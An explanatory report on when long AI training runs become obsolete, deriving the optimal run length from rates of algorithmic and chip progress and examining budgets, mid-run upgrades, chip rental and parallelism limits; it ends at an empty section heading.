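# When a long AI training run becomes obsolete: algorithmic progress and the choice between starting now and waiting

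## What it means for a training run to become obsolete

A training run is the process that turns a neural network with random starting values into a working AI model. It occupies a set of chips almost continuously for days, weeks or months. During that time, researchers find training methods that need less computation, and chip makers sell faster chips for the same price. A run that has already started mostly doesn't benefit from these improvements. If it lasts long enough, it can become obsolete before it ends, in the sense that a competitor who starts later, with better methods and chips, can finish on the same day with a better model.

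The reasoning is older than large AI models. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when someone with a long calculation should delay buying a computer because the same money would later buy a faster one. The paper, which calls this delay "slacking", is partly a joke, but its algebra is sound. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI and included better algorithms as a further reason to wait. They concluded that training runs of large models would probably stay under 14 to 15 months.

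### What a developer fixes at the start

A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which specifies how those numbers turn an input into an output. To train a language model, a program feeds it text split into tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This long first stage, called pre-training, repeats the process over trillions of tokens. In the later stages, called post-training, developers use selected examples and rewards for good answers to shape the model's behaviour and reasoning.

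*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that pre-training typically still takes most of the computation, though the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% into post-training for its R1 reasoning model. The study adds that continual updates and multi-stage training make it harder to say where one run stops and the next begins. The argument about obsolescence mostly concerns pre-training, because it takes the longest and costs the most to redo.

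Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a frank account of how the company, which builds and hosts open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Before launch, the team chose an architecture close to that of Meta's Llama models and tested changes to it in short trial runs. It chose the data mixture (the shares of web text, code, mathematics and different languages) in much the same way. The full run then trained the model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia H100 chips for nearly a month.

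About 1 trillion tokens into a first attempt, the new model did worse in tests than a predecessor with little more than half as many parameters. The cause was a bug in how the software set the parameters' starting values. The team judged that if it continued, the new model would probably be no better than the old one at almost twice the cost, so it fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch.

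The architecture is about as hard to change as the starting values. Learned parameters work only in the network that produced them, so a developer who hears of a better architecture in the second month can seldom simply switch to it. The training data is easier to change. GPT-3 and the early Llama models were trained on one mixture throughout, but SmolLM3 had three: 8 trillion tokens of general material, then 2 trillion with better-filtered code and mathematics, then 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning. Hugging Face planned those changes in advance, but while training the earlier SmolLM2, it saw that mathematics and code were lagging, so it built new datasets and added them mid-run.

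Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer can also stop a run, save a checkpoint (the parameters and the state of the procedure that adjusts them), and resume on different chips. But they treat the algorithmic recipe as more or less fixed from the start. The example of SmolLM3 suggests that this is roughly right for architecture but too strict for data.

Starting over with a better recipe is rarely an option. *No Second Run* (2026), SII and Xinxu AI's account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, reports that such a run takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours over months and that most projects have the resources for only one at full length.

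### Compute, and what a unit of it is worth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, which puts SmolLM3's run at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about fifty times SmolLM3's total.

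Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Sevilla and colleagues assumed about 6.3 × 10¹⁰ for 2022. At that rate, a billion dollars' worth of chips running continuously would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), is the classic measurement. It counted the training operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44. "Algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since better data can also lower the count. The research organisation Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for that reason. Here, "algorithmic progress" covers algorithms, data and training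 methods.

*No Second Run* describes a similar case on a small scale, within one project. The team stopped two pilot runs, after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and revised its data and settings each time before starting the main run. The main run averaged 56.83 points over 22 benchmarks after 1 trillion tokens, while the second pilot had averaged 56.48 after 3 trillion. If each token took the same computation, the revisions cut the compute needed for that score to about a third within a three-month project. Part of the gain came from fixing the team's own mistakes, and a benchmark average measures capability only roughly.

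Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how much more efficient the methods have become since a chosen starting date. Hernandez and Brown describe it as the compute a developer would need to reach today's results by only scaling up the old models. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and, by their measure, the methods became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. They call the 7.5-million figure speculative and think 25 is probably too low.

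### Converting one rate into another

Different authors express the same speed of progress in different ways: as a yearly multiplier m ("three times a year"), as a halving time h (how long until the required compute falls by half), or as a continuous growth rate g. The conversions are

g = ln m, m = e^g, h = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

with h in years. After t years, efficiency has grown by a factor of e^(gt), which is the same as m^t. For chips, whose performance rises, h is a doubling time.

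*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months. With a halving time of two-thirds of a year, g is 0.693 / 0.667, or 1.04, and m is 2.83, which is nearly the same as "three times a year". In a later update of the run-length calculation, Epoch AI uses a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for chips.

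| Rate | Yearly multiplier m | Halving or doubling time | Growth rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.72 | 15.4 months | 0.54 |
| Language models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2.83 | 8 months | 1.04 |
| Algorithms, updated calculation (Epoch AI) | 3 | 7.6 months | 1.10 |
| Chip price-performance, updated calculation (Epoch AI) | 1.35 | 27.7 months | 0.30 |
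| Moore's law as of 1999 (Gottbrath and colleagues) | 1.59 | 18 months | 0.46 |

(Hernandez and Brown themselves give 16 months for the image classifiers; a factor of 44 over exactly seven years works out at slightly less.)

Growth rates are convenient, even if they look less natural than the other two measures, because they add when two kinds of progress act together. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, the combined factor is 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 a year, and the combined growth rate is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40. The inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, is also the optimal run length in the simplest model.

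### Two runs on the same machine

Suppose, for illustration, that training methods become three times as efficient every year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is closer to 10 times, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Suppose also that a cluster of chips never changes. One unit is the effective compute that this cluster delivers in a year with the methods of year zero.

Run A starts at once and trains for three years with its starting methods, accumulating 3 units of effective compute. Run B starts two years later on an identical cluster, when methods are 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient, and accumulates 9 units in one year of training. Both runs finish on the same day, but B has three times the effective compute of A and has used a third of the machine time.

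If B's developer used as much machine time as A's, by running three such clusters for one year, B would reach 27 units. Waiting longer eventually lowers the total. A run that starts six months before the deadline has methods 15.6 times as efficient but only half a year to use them, and ends with 7.8 units, fewer than the 9 that B reaches with one cluster.

B does not need the threefold rate to come out ahead. It trains for a third of the time, so its methods must be more than three times as efficient as A's, which over two years takes a yearly multiplier above 1.73. Hernandez and Brown measured almost exactly that rate for image classifiers. At their rate, the two runs would end with about the same effective compute, though B would have used far less machine time.

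The sum also makes the questionable assumption that one efficiency number applies to runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, defines the gain as a function of compute. If a new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old one's performance at compute C, the gain is f(C), which may vary with C. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny network and a factor of ten on a huge one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual formula, capability as algorithms times compute, misspecified because progress so far has favoured large scales. In its extreme case, capability eventually stalls once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

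Run B uses a third of run A's training compute, so it needs only a threefold gain, measured at A's scale, to match A. If the ninefold gain appears only in very large runs, B's lead is smaller than that figure implies, but A does better only if scale-dependence removes more than two-thirds of the gain.

*GATE* lists two other simplifications that are harder to quantify. Some steps of training must happen one after another, so the developer with three clusters may not get the full 27 units in a year. Methods may also improve faster at reproducing old capabilities than at reaching new ones. The clearest case is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reproduce a known capability with fewer resources but doesn't give them access to a higher one. If B's advantage were entirely of this kind, B could match A with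 fewer resources and still not surpass it.

### Outcompeted, wasteful or displaced

People call a training run obsolete for at least three reasons, and one can apply to a run when another does not.

A training run can be obsolete because it is outcompeted, meaning that a run with the same cost and finishing date would have produced a better model by starting later. Run A is obsolete in this sense, since a run of equal cost that started two years later would have finished at the same time with far more effective compute. Sevilla and colleagues use this meaning. The limit on useful run length is based on it, so it also applies to everything that tests or shifts the limit: the assumptions behind it, the recorded lengths of real runs, upgrades during a run, and changes in the speed of progress.

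A run can also be wasteful, meaning that a later start would have reached the same goal with less machine time. A developer who wanted only A's 3 units could have waited one year, trained for one year with methods three times as efficient, and finished a year before A with a third of the machine time. A run can be wasteful even if starting later would not have finished sooner. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, one person computes for 40 months while another goes to the beach for two years and then buys a machine about two and a half times as fast. They finish at about the same time, but the early starter has used a computer for two years longer.

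How much a developer loses when a run becomes obsolete depends on what else the chips could have done. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique of Sevilla and colleagues' model, points out that companies go on using or renting out their chips after a run ends, and that developers care about speed and cost as well as getting the best result by a deadline. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so they apply most directly to wasted computation. Using them to estimate the limit on run length requires assuming that methods that achieve old results with less computation also make new results better.

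Finally, a model can be displaced, meaning that a better or cheaper model replaces it soon after its run finishes and people start using it. The history of overtaken models concerns this kind of obsolescence. Displacement can happen almost at once. Hugging Face warns would-be developers that strong open models come out nearly every day, and that a team may spend months building something that already exists. But displacement alone is poor evidence that a run was too long. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then a year after run B ends another developer can match its 9 units with a third of the training compute, and B's developer could not have prevented that by choosing a better starting date.

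## When to start: the calculation behind the limit on run length

Run B beat run A by starting two years later, but waiting another six months would have reduced its lead. So there is a best starting date, which can be found with a little calculus. Gottbrath and colleagues calculated how soon a job of a given size could finish, while Sevilla and colleagues calculated how much training a developer could do by a given date. Both calculations lead to the same run length.

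### A job of fixed size

Gottbrath and colleagues, who worked at the University of Arizona's observatory, measured a job by N, the number of months it would take on the best machine that a fixed sum of money buys today. Under Moore's law as they stated it, the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone who waits s months therefore gets a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job finishes after

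s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

The first term grows by a month for every month of waiting. The second term, the running time, shrinks at a rate of ln 2 / 18, or about 3.9% a month. Waiting is worthwhile as long as 3.9% of the running time is more than a month, which means as long as the running time is above

t_c = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

They call t_c the critical timescale. It is also the time in which Moore's law multiplies speed by e, about 2.72. A job that takes less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts today. With a longer job, the best plan is to wait until a new machine would need exactly 26 months for it. Setting N × 2^(−s/18) equal to t_c and solving for s gives the best delay:

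s* = t_c ln(N / t_c)

The paper's worked example is a job that would take 41.2 months if started now. Dividing 41.2 by 26 gives 1.59, whose natural logarithm is 0.46, and multiplying that by 26 gives a delay of 12 months. After a year of what the paper calls "goofing around", a new machine is 1.59 times as fast and does the job in 26 months. Waiting therefore brings the total to 38 months and saves 3.25 months.

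That is only 8% of the original time, and savings near the threshold are always small. Gottbrath and colleagues overstate them at one point, reading from a graph that a ten-month wait brings a 40-month job forward by five months, when their own formula gives 2.8. Longer jobs gain much more. By the same formula, someone with a ten-year job should wait 40 months and will finish after five and a half years in total. Doubling the size of a job that is already above the threshold adds 18 months of waiting but leaves the run itself at 26 months.

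The person with the 41.2-month job can also choose from a wide range of start dates. Waiting 26 months before buying means finishing on about the same day as starting at once, and any shorter wait is at least as good as none. The calculation for AI allows similar flexibility.

In *Simulations*, a survey of the pitfalls of molecular simulation, Frenkel (2012) compares a group that starts a calculation now on the most powerful computer available with competitors who wait for a faster one. Under Moore's law, computers become e times faster every 2.17 years, so the group that starts now finishes first if its calculation takes less than that. Frenkel concludes that it isn't useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He admits that this estimate is "very oversimplified". It assumes that nobody upgrades their computer after choosing it and that Moore's law, which he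 calls an extrapolation, continues to hold.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to starships and called it the "wait calculation". A crew that leaves now may arrive to find that people who left later, in a faster ship, have already settled the place. Kennedy argued that there is still a best time to leave, because waiting time plus travel time has a minimum. In his example, quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, Barnard's Star is six light years away and would take 12,000 years to reach at 150 kilometres per second. If attainable speed doubles every century, a wait of about 690 years shortens the voyage to 100, for a total of 790. The formula for s* puts the exact minimum a little earlier, with 638 years of waiting and 144 of travel, or 782 in all. Anyone who leaves after that date arrives later. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive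 Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that the top speed of vehicles has doubled about every 15 years since 1804. At that rate, waiting makes no sense for any trip that would already take less than 21.6 years (15 / ln 2).

These calculations assume that progress happens whether or not anyone starts. A reader of Centauri Dreams questioned that assumption in a comment on Kennedy's paper. The reader had run a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But the reader argued that if everyone had waited, computer sales would have collapsed and the faster machines would never have come. A developer deciding when to start a single run can mostly ignore this effect, but it matters more if the developer's own training runs are an important source of better methods.

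### A fixed deadline

Sevilla and colleagues model a developer that has a fixed budget and must finish training by a date T. The developer chooses only the start date, S, when it spends the whole budget on chips and begins the run. It then keeps the same chips and methods until T.

Suppose that whatever the developer gains by waiting improves exponentially at a growth rate g. If the budget would buy E₀ of effective compute per year at time zero, it buys E₀ e^(gS) per year at time S. The run lasts T − S years, so by the deadline it has accumulated

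E(S) = E₀ e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best S, differentiate:

dE/dS = E₀ e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign depends on the brackets alone. If more than 1/g years remain before the deadline, the derivative is positive and the developer gains by waiting. If less than 1/g remains, every further day of waiting lowers the total. The maximum is where the brackets equal zero:

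L = T − S = 1/g

We can get the same answer without calculus. Waiting one more day makes the run faster by a fraction g × (one day) but also removes one day out of T − S. The gain and the loss cancel when g = 1/(T − S).

The budget and today's chip speed have dropped out of the answer, and so has the deadline itself. A developer whose deadline moves back by a year should start a year later and train for just as long. (If the deadline is already closer than 1/g, the developer should start at once.)

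Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the model with a budget of $1 billion and a deadline of 2030, counting only improvements in chips. They start from the price-performance of chips in 2022 and assume it grows at a rate of 0.281 a year. A developer who bought chips at the start of 2022 and ran them for eight years would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. Buying at the start of 2029 and running for one year would give 1.4 × 10²⁸. The best plan is to buy in mid-2026 and run for a little over three and a half years, which would give 2.5 × 10²⁸.

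The critical time of 26 months is this same 1/g, with the growth rate of Moore's law in place of g. The plan that finishes a given job soonest also gets the most work done by its finish date, because a plan that could do more by then would have finished the job earlier. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months at today's computing speed can be finished in 38 months at the earliest, by waiting for 12 months and computing for 26. With a fixed deadline of 38 months, the same plan completes the most work possible, which is again 41.2 months' worth at today's speed.

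Run B comes close to this optimum. With methods improving threefold a year, the optimal run length, 1/g, is 10.9 months. Run B trained for 12 months and reached 9 units, compared with a best possible total of 9.04 by that deadline.

### The limit in months

The best run length now depends only on g, which depends on what the developer gains by waiting. Each additional kind of progress increases g and so shortens the best run.

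Counting only improvements in chips, at 0.281 a year, Sevilla and colleagues get a best run length of 3.6 years. They then add algorithmic progress at 0.541 a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, which brings the total to 0.822. The best length falls to 1.2 years, which Sevilla and colleagues give as 14 to 15 months in their main conclusion.

Another variant also lets the developer's budget grow. The compute that developers put into large runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of about 1.31 a year. Subtracting the part due to better chips leaves 1.03 for rising spending. A developer who can expect almost three times the money next year has a strong reason to wait, and the best run length falls to 6.5 months. This assumes that the run cannot use money that arrives after it starts. In a case added in May 2026, the developer spends new money on new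 chips mid-run but keeps the original methods, and the best length is 10.2 months.

| What improves while the developer waits | Growth rate g | Best run length 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2022 estimate | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms, 2022 estimate | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, 2022 estimate | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, 2025 update | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
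| Chips and algorithms, with the 2026 figure for chips | 1.50 | 8.0 months |

Readers who look up the original may find different numbers. In 2023, Sevilla and colleagues corrected the calculation that includes rising budgets. The results table has the corrected figures, but the summary still gives "less than 3 months" and the conclusion still gives 2.5 months.

They called the speed of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that image classifiers understated it. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with its newer rates, a 3-fold improvement a year for algorithms (based on language models) and 1.35-fold for chips. Their combined growth rate of 1.40 gives a best length of 8.6 months. Epoch AI left out rising budgets because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold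 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. If that growth were counted in full as a reason to wait, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about 4.5.

Epoch AI also carried the uncertainty in its inputs through the calculation and got an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Nearly all of that width comes from algorithms, for which its range is 2 to 6 times a year. If chips improve by 1.35 a year, the slow end of that range gives a best length of 12.1 months and the fast end gives 5.7. The range for chips, 1.25 to 1.47 a year, moves the answer only between 9.1 and 8.1 months when algorithms improve threefold. (Taking the slow ends of both ranges together gives 13.1 months, less than the 14.2 at the top of the interval. Rounding of the published "2x" may account for the difference.)

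More recent data on chips barely changes the result. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got for each dollar, after inflation, rose by 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025. This estimate averages over the chips bought in each quarter, so it depends on what customers chose as well as on what was for sale. Replacing 1.35 with 1.49 shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 8.0.

The improvement was uneven, though. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. If a developer had assumed that each rate was permanent and that algorithmic progress was threefold, the formula would have given a run length of 10.4 months in the slow period and 6.7 in the fast one. That gap is much larger than the one between 8.0 and 8.6 months, so it probably makes sense to treat those two results as the same.

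Few developers plan around a fixed deadline, so Sevilla and colleagues use competition to get from a best run length to a limit. Their argument doesn't require developers to know the formula. Many companies start runs at different times, and among those that release a model in a given quarter, the one whose run was closest to the best length will have used the most compute. Companies that train for much longer or much shorter "will be outclassed". The argument assumes that competitors have similar budgets, since a company with ten times the money could stay competitive despite a badly timed run. It also assumes that bad timing is a large disadvantage.

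### What a badly timed run loses

Neither Sevilla and colleagues nor Epoch AI calculates how much a developer loses by training for longer or shorter than the best length. The figures below are this report's own calculations, made directly from the formula for E(S).

Take a run that lasts x times the best length. It lasts x/g years and must start at T − x/g. Putting that date into the formula gives

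E = E₀ e^(gT) × (x/g) × e^(−x).

For a run of exactly the best length, x is 1. Dividing the general case by that one cancels everything except x:

share of the best effective compute = x e^(1−x)

A run half the best length achieves 82% of the maximum effective compute, and a run twice the best length achieves 74%. For small errors in length, the fraction of effective compute lost is roughly half the square of the fractional error, so a run that is 20% too long or too short loses only about 2%.

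A shortfall in effective compute is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into time. A competitor of equal means who trained for the best length could have reached the same effective compute earlier, by (x − 1 − ln x)/g years. With a best length of 8.6 months, the results are:

| Run length | Multiple of the best length | Share of the best effective compute | How much earlier a well-timed run could have got there |
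|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 0.5 | 82% | 1.7 months |
| 8.6 months | 1 | 100% | – |
| 12.9 months | 1.5 | 91% | 0.8 months |
| 17.2 months | 2 | 74% | 2.6 months |
| 25.8 months | 3 | 41% | 7.7 months |
| 36 months | 4.2 | 17% | 15 months |

Effective compute changes little near the optimal run length. Any run between about 5.2 and 13.1 months keeps at least 90% of the maximum, and a run of 14.6 months, the limit from 2022, keeps 84% at the updated rates. "Outclassed" is therefore too strong for a developer who trains for a year, since a few weeks' difference in release dates or a moderately larger budget could easily hide the loss. The word does fit a developer who trains for three years and ends up with about a sixth of the effective compute the same money could have bought.

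A run of half the best length ends with more effective compute than a run of double the best length, and it ties up the developer's hardware for only a quarter as long. A developer who is unsure of the best length, and who could use the chips for something else, should therefore err on the short side.

The flatness also makes the wide interval around 8.6 months less of a problem than it looks. A run planned for 8.6 months still achieves 94% of the best effective compute if the true best length is 6.1 months, and 90% if it is 14.2 months.

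The uncertainty matters much more for very long runs. A three-year run achieves 55% of the best possible effective compute if the best length is 14.2 months, but only 4% if it is 6.1 months. If algorithms stopped improving but chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the best length would be 40 months, and a three-year run would lose less than 1%.

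## Which assumptions lengthen or shorten the limit

The 8.6-month figure assumes a developer who spends a fixed sum on chips on the first day, uses them only for one run, and never changes the methods. Few real developers fit this description. Sevilla and colleagues listed six assumptions behind their calculation and relaxed each one, and critics have questioned others. Some of these assumptions change the limit by a month or two, while others, taken literally, mean that no run length is best.

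Below, g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates for hardware (chips), software (algorithms) and investment (budgets). Calculations without a cited source are this report's own and use the 2025 rates, a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for chips.

### Growing budgets and chips added mid-run

If a run can't use money that arrives after it starts, budget growth, g_I, adds to the other growth rates. With the 2022 figures for chips and budgets, and no algorithmic progress, including it shortens the best run length from 3.6 years to 9.1 months.

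Sevilla and colleagues then let the developer buy new chips as money comes in and add them to the run. Rising budgets no longer affect the best length, which returns to 1/g_H, or 3.6 years. A developer who starts today and one who starts tomorrow will both spend next month's money on next month's chips, and those chips will work for the same time until the deadline. The choice affects only the money already in hand, and the trade-off is the same as with a fixed budget: waiting a day buys slightly better chips but leaves one day less to use them.

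The cancellation breaks down if algorithms improve while the run keeps its original methods, because the newly bought chips then run on old methods too. Let R be the number of operations per year that the first batch of chips performs, and F the total number of operations in the run, including those on chips bought later. Waiting a day costs a day's work at rate R. In return, the first batch is better by g_H for all L years, and better methods raise the value of everything in F. The gains and the loss balance when

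g_H L + g_S F/R = 1.

Writing out F for a budget that grows exponentially gives the equation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, in an analysis developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo:

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H L + (g_S g_I/(g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

No formula gives L directly, but a computer can find it easily. At the 2022 rates (0.281 for chips, 1.03 for budgets and 0.541 for algorithms), L is 10.2 months. In a run of that length, the chips bought during the run do about two-thirds as much work as the first batch. The developer therefore has more to gain from better methods than one with a fixed budget, whose best run length at the same rates is 14.6 months.

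If algorithms improve threefold a year and the other two rates stay the same, the equation gives a limit of 6.7 months. The limit depends little on how fast budgets grow. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Using that factor with the 2025 rates gives 6.9 months, and using Epoch AI's more recent factor of 3.5 gives 6.4 months.

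| Budget | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, newer rates (budgets 3.5-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Growing, with chips added mid-run | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Growing, with nothing added | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |

By this equation, Epoch AI was only partly justified in leaving rising budgets out of its 2025 update. If methods are fixed at the start, a limit of 8.6 months is about two months too long for a developer whose budget is growing this fast.

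### New methods adopted mid-run

A developer who can also change methods mid-run has less reason to wait. This report extends the model to cover this case by assuming that a run adopts a share f of the algorithmic progress made after it starts, while its budget and chips stay fixed. The run keeps its original recipe at f = 0 and always uses the best current methods at f = 1.

At time t, a run that started at S has the benefit of all progress up to S and a share f of the progress since then. Its methods have therefore improved by a factor of e^(g_S × [S + f(t − S)]), and its chips by e^(g_H × S). To keep the algebra short, let

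a = (1 − f) g_S + g_H and b = f g_S.

Here a is the part of progress that a developer can get only by waiting, and b is the part that reaches a run already under way. Adding up the work from S to the deadline T gives

E(S) = E₀ e^(aS) × (e^(bT) − e^(bS)) / b.

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a(e^(bT) − e^(bS)) = b e^(bS). Dividing by e^(bS) and writing L for T − S turns this into e^(bL) = 1 + b/a, so

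L = ln(1 + f g_S / ((1 − f) g_S + g_H)) / (f g_S).

As f approaches zero, this becomes the familiar 1/(g_S + g_H).

| Share of new methods adopted mid-run | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 months |
| One quarter | 9.6 months |
| One half | 10.9 months |
| Three quarters | 13.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months |

Adopting half of all algorithmic progress during the run lengthens the limit by little more than two months. Even adopting all of it leaves a limit, because the run still uses the chips it started with. Starting a day earlier adds a day of training when the methods are least efficient, but it also means using slightly worse chips for the whole run. Over 16.8 months, methods become 4.7 times as efficient, so a day's work at the start is worth only about a fifth of a day's work at the end.

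This is also why the limit is 16.8 months rather than the 40 months that improvements in chips alone would give. Fast algorithmic progress devalues early work even in a run that adopts every improvement. If chips stopped improving as well, a would be zero at f = 1 and the limit would disappear, because starting earlier would have no disadvantage.

If a run can adopt all new methods as they appear, chips bought mid-run use current methods no matter when the run began. Growing budgets then again have no effect on the best length, which stays at 16.8 months. The formula assumes that a run can switch methods without overhead and that the work already done keeps its value, so it probably overstates what a real run would gain. SmolLM3 changed its data during training but kept its architecture fixed, which suggests that f, the share of progress a run can adopt, is somewhere between the extremes.

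### Rented chips and chips that keep their value

The basic model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of one run. A developer who rents pays only for the hours used, so a thousand chips for a year cost about as much as twelve thousand for a month. The shorter run can start eleven months later and finish on the same date, using better methods and usually better chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model doesn't apply to a renter who needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. Such a developer should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips.

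In *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, Nick Gabrieli extends this objection to developers who buy their chips. Because the chips stay useful after the run, buying them close to the deadline costs much less than the model implies. Gabrieli points out that if developers could rent any quantity of chips for any length of time, the best start date in the model would always be the last possible moment.

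Suppose chips lose 30% of their value each year and the developer can sell them when the run ends. For $1 billion in depreciation, the developer can use a $4.4 billion cluster for 8.6 months or a $34 billion cluster for one month. The two runs perform a similar number of operations, but the short one starts 7.6 months later and ends with more than twice the effective compute.

Changing the depreciation rate doesn't restore the limit. In this version of the model, the shortest run is best unless chips lose more than about 94% of their value in a year.

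Investors and analysts currently disagree about how fast AI chips lose value, but either side's figures would favour a short run. Fortune (2025) reported the investor Michael Burry's estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. It also reported that the research firm Alpine Macro disagreed, arguing that new software speeds up old chips and that answering users' queries keeps them in demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, a model from 2020.

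A better reply to Gabrieli is that nobody can buy and then sell $34 billion of chips within a month. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a robust second-hand market is an illusion, since buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have those are largely the ones with chips to sell. The same article predicted that H100s would become uneconomic "at any rental price" in data centres short of power once Blackwell chips became common. That looks wrong so far. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says H100 rents rose nearly 60% over the year to November 2026, though it mentions tighter credit as a possible cause.

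High rents help owners but make it hard to rent a huge cluster at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from early 2026, described a run on chips at cloud providers. Late that year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A renter who counts on cheap capacity just before a deadline therefore takes a considerable risk. Even so, rising rents alone wouldn't make waiting a mistake. If the rent of a given chip rises 60% in a year while methods improve threefold, a dollar of rent still buys 1.9 times as much effective compute as before.

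Large developers don't need to sell or rent out their chips after a run, because they can move them to the next run or to serving customers. A developer that has planned a ten-month run on a tenth of its chips could instead wait nine months and train on all of them for one month. This would take the same chip-time but use methods that are 2.3 times as efficient. For such a company, the value of chips after the run is a strong reason to train for less than 8.6 months. Its other work and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips stop it from shortening the run to a week or a day.

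### How many chips can work together

Training can't be split into independent pieces, because the program adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of text, before the next batch begins. Within a batch, each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Developers can spread the work over more chips by using larger batches, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, extra text in a batch adds little to what the model learns from it. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, which takes up a larger share of the time as their number grows.

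*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models these bottlenecks for a three-month run with the technology of the time. It found that above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the run becomes impossible however many chips the developer has, because the unavoidable delays in each step add up to more than three months. The largest run at the time was about a hundred times smaller than the lower threshold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the trend to reach that threshold in about three years, around the end of 2027.

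Their formulas also show that the threshold, measured as the compute of the largest efficient run, grows with the square of the run's duration. The number of chips that can work together efficiently grows in proportion to the size of the model, if batch size and depth stay the same. Twice the time therefore allows a model twice as large on twice as many chips. Under compute-optimal scaling, the larger model also needs twice as much data, so the run uses four times the compute.

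This rules out the last-minute run. If a three-month run can use 10²⁸ FLOP, a one-month run can use about 10²⁷ and a one-day run only about 10²⁴. The same rule can also lengthen the best run. If a developer is limited only by this bottleneck and not by money, the compute it can use grows with the square of the training time. The L in the formula for effective compute then becomes L², and the best length doubles to 2/g, which is 17 months at the 2025 rates, or 22 if newer chips do nothing to ease the bottleneck.

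These are extreme cases, and the thresholds are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that larger batches or wider, shallower networks could raise the thresholds considerably. Even so, dividing the work among more chips adds little cost when a run is well below the threshold, so short runs do well there. As developers approach the threshold, adding chips becomes a less effective way to shorten a run.

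### Chips that arrive in generations

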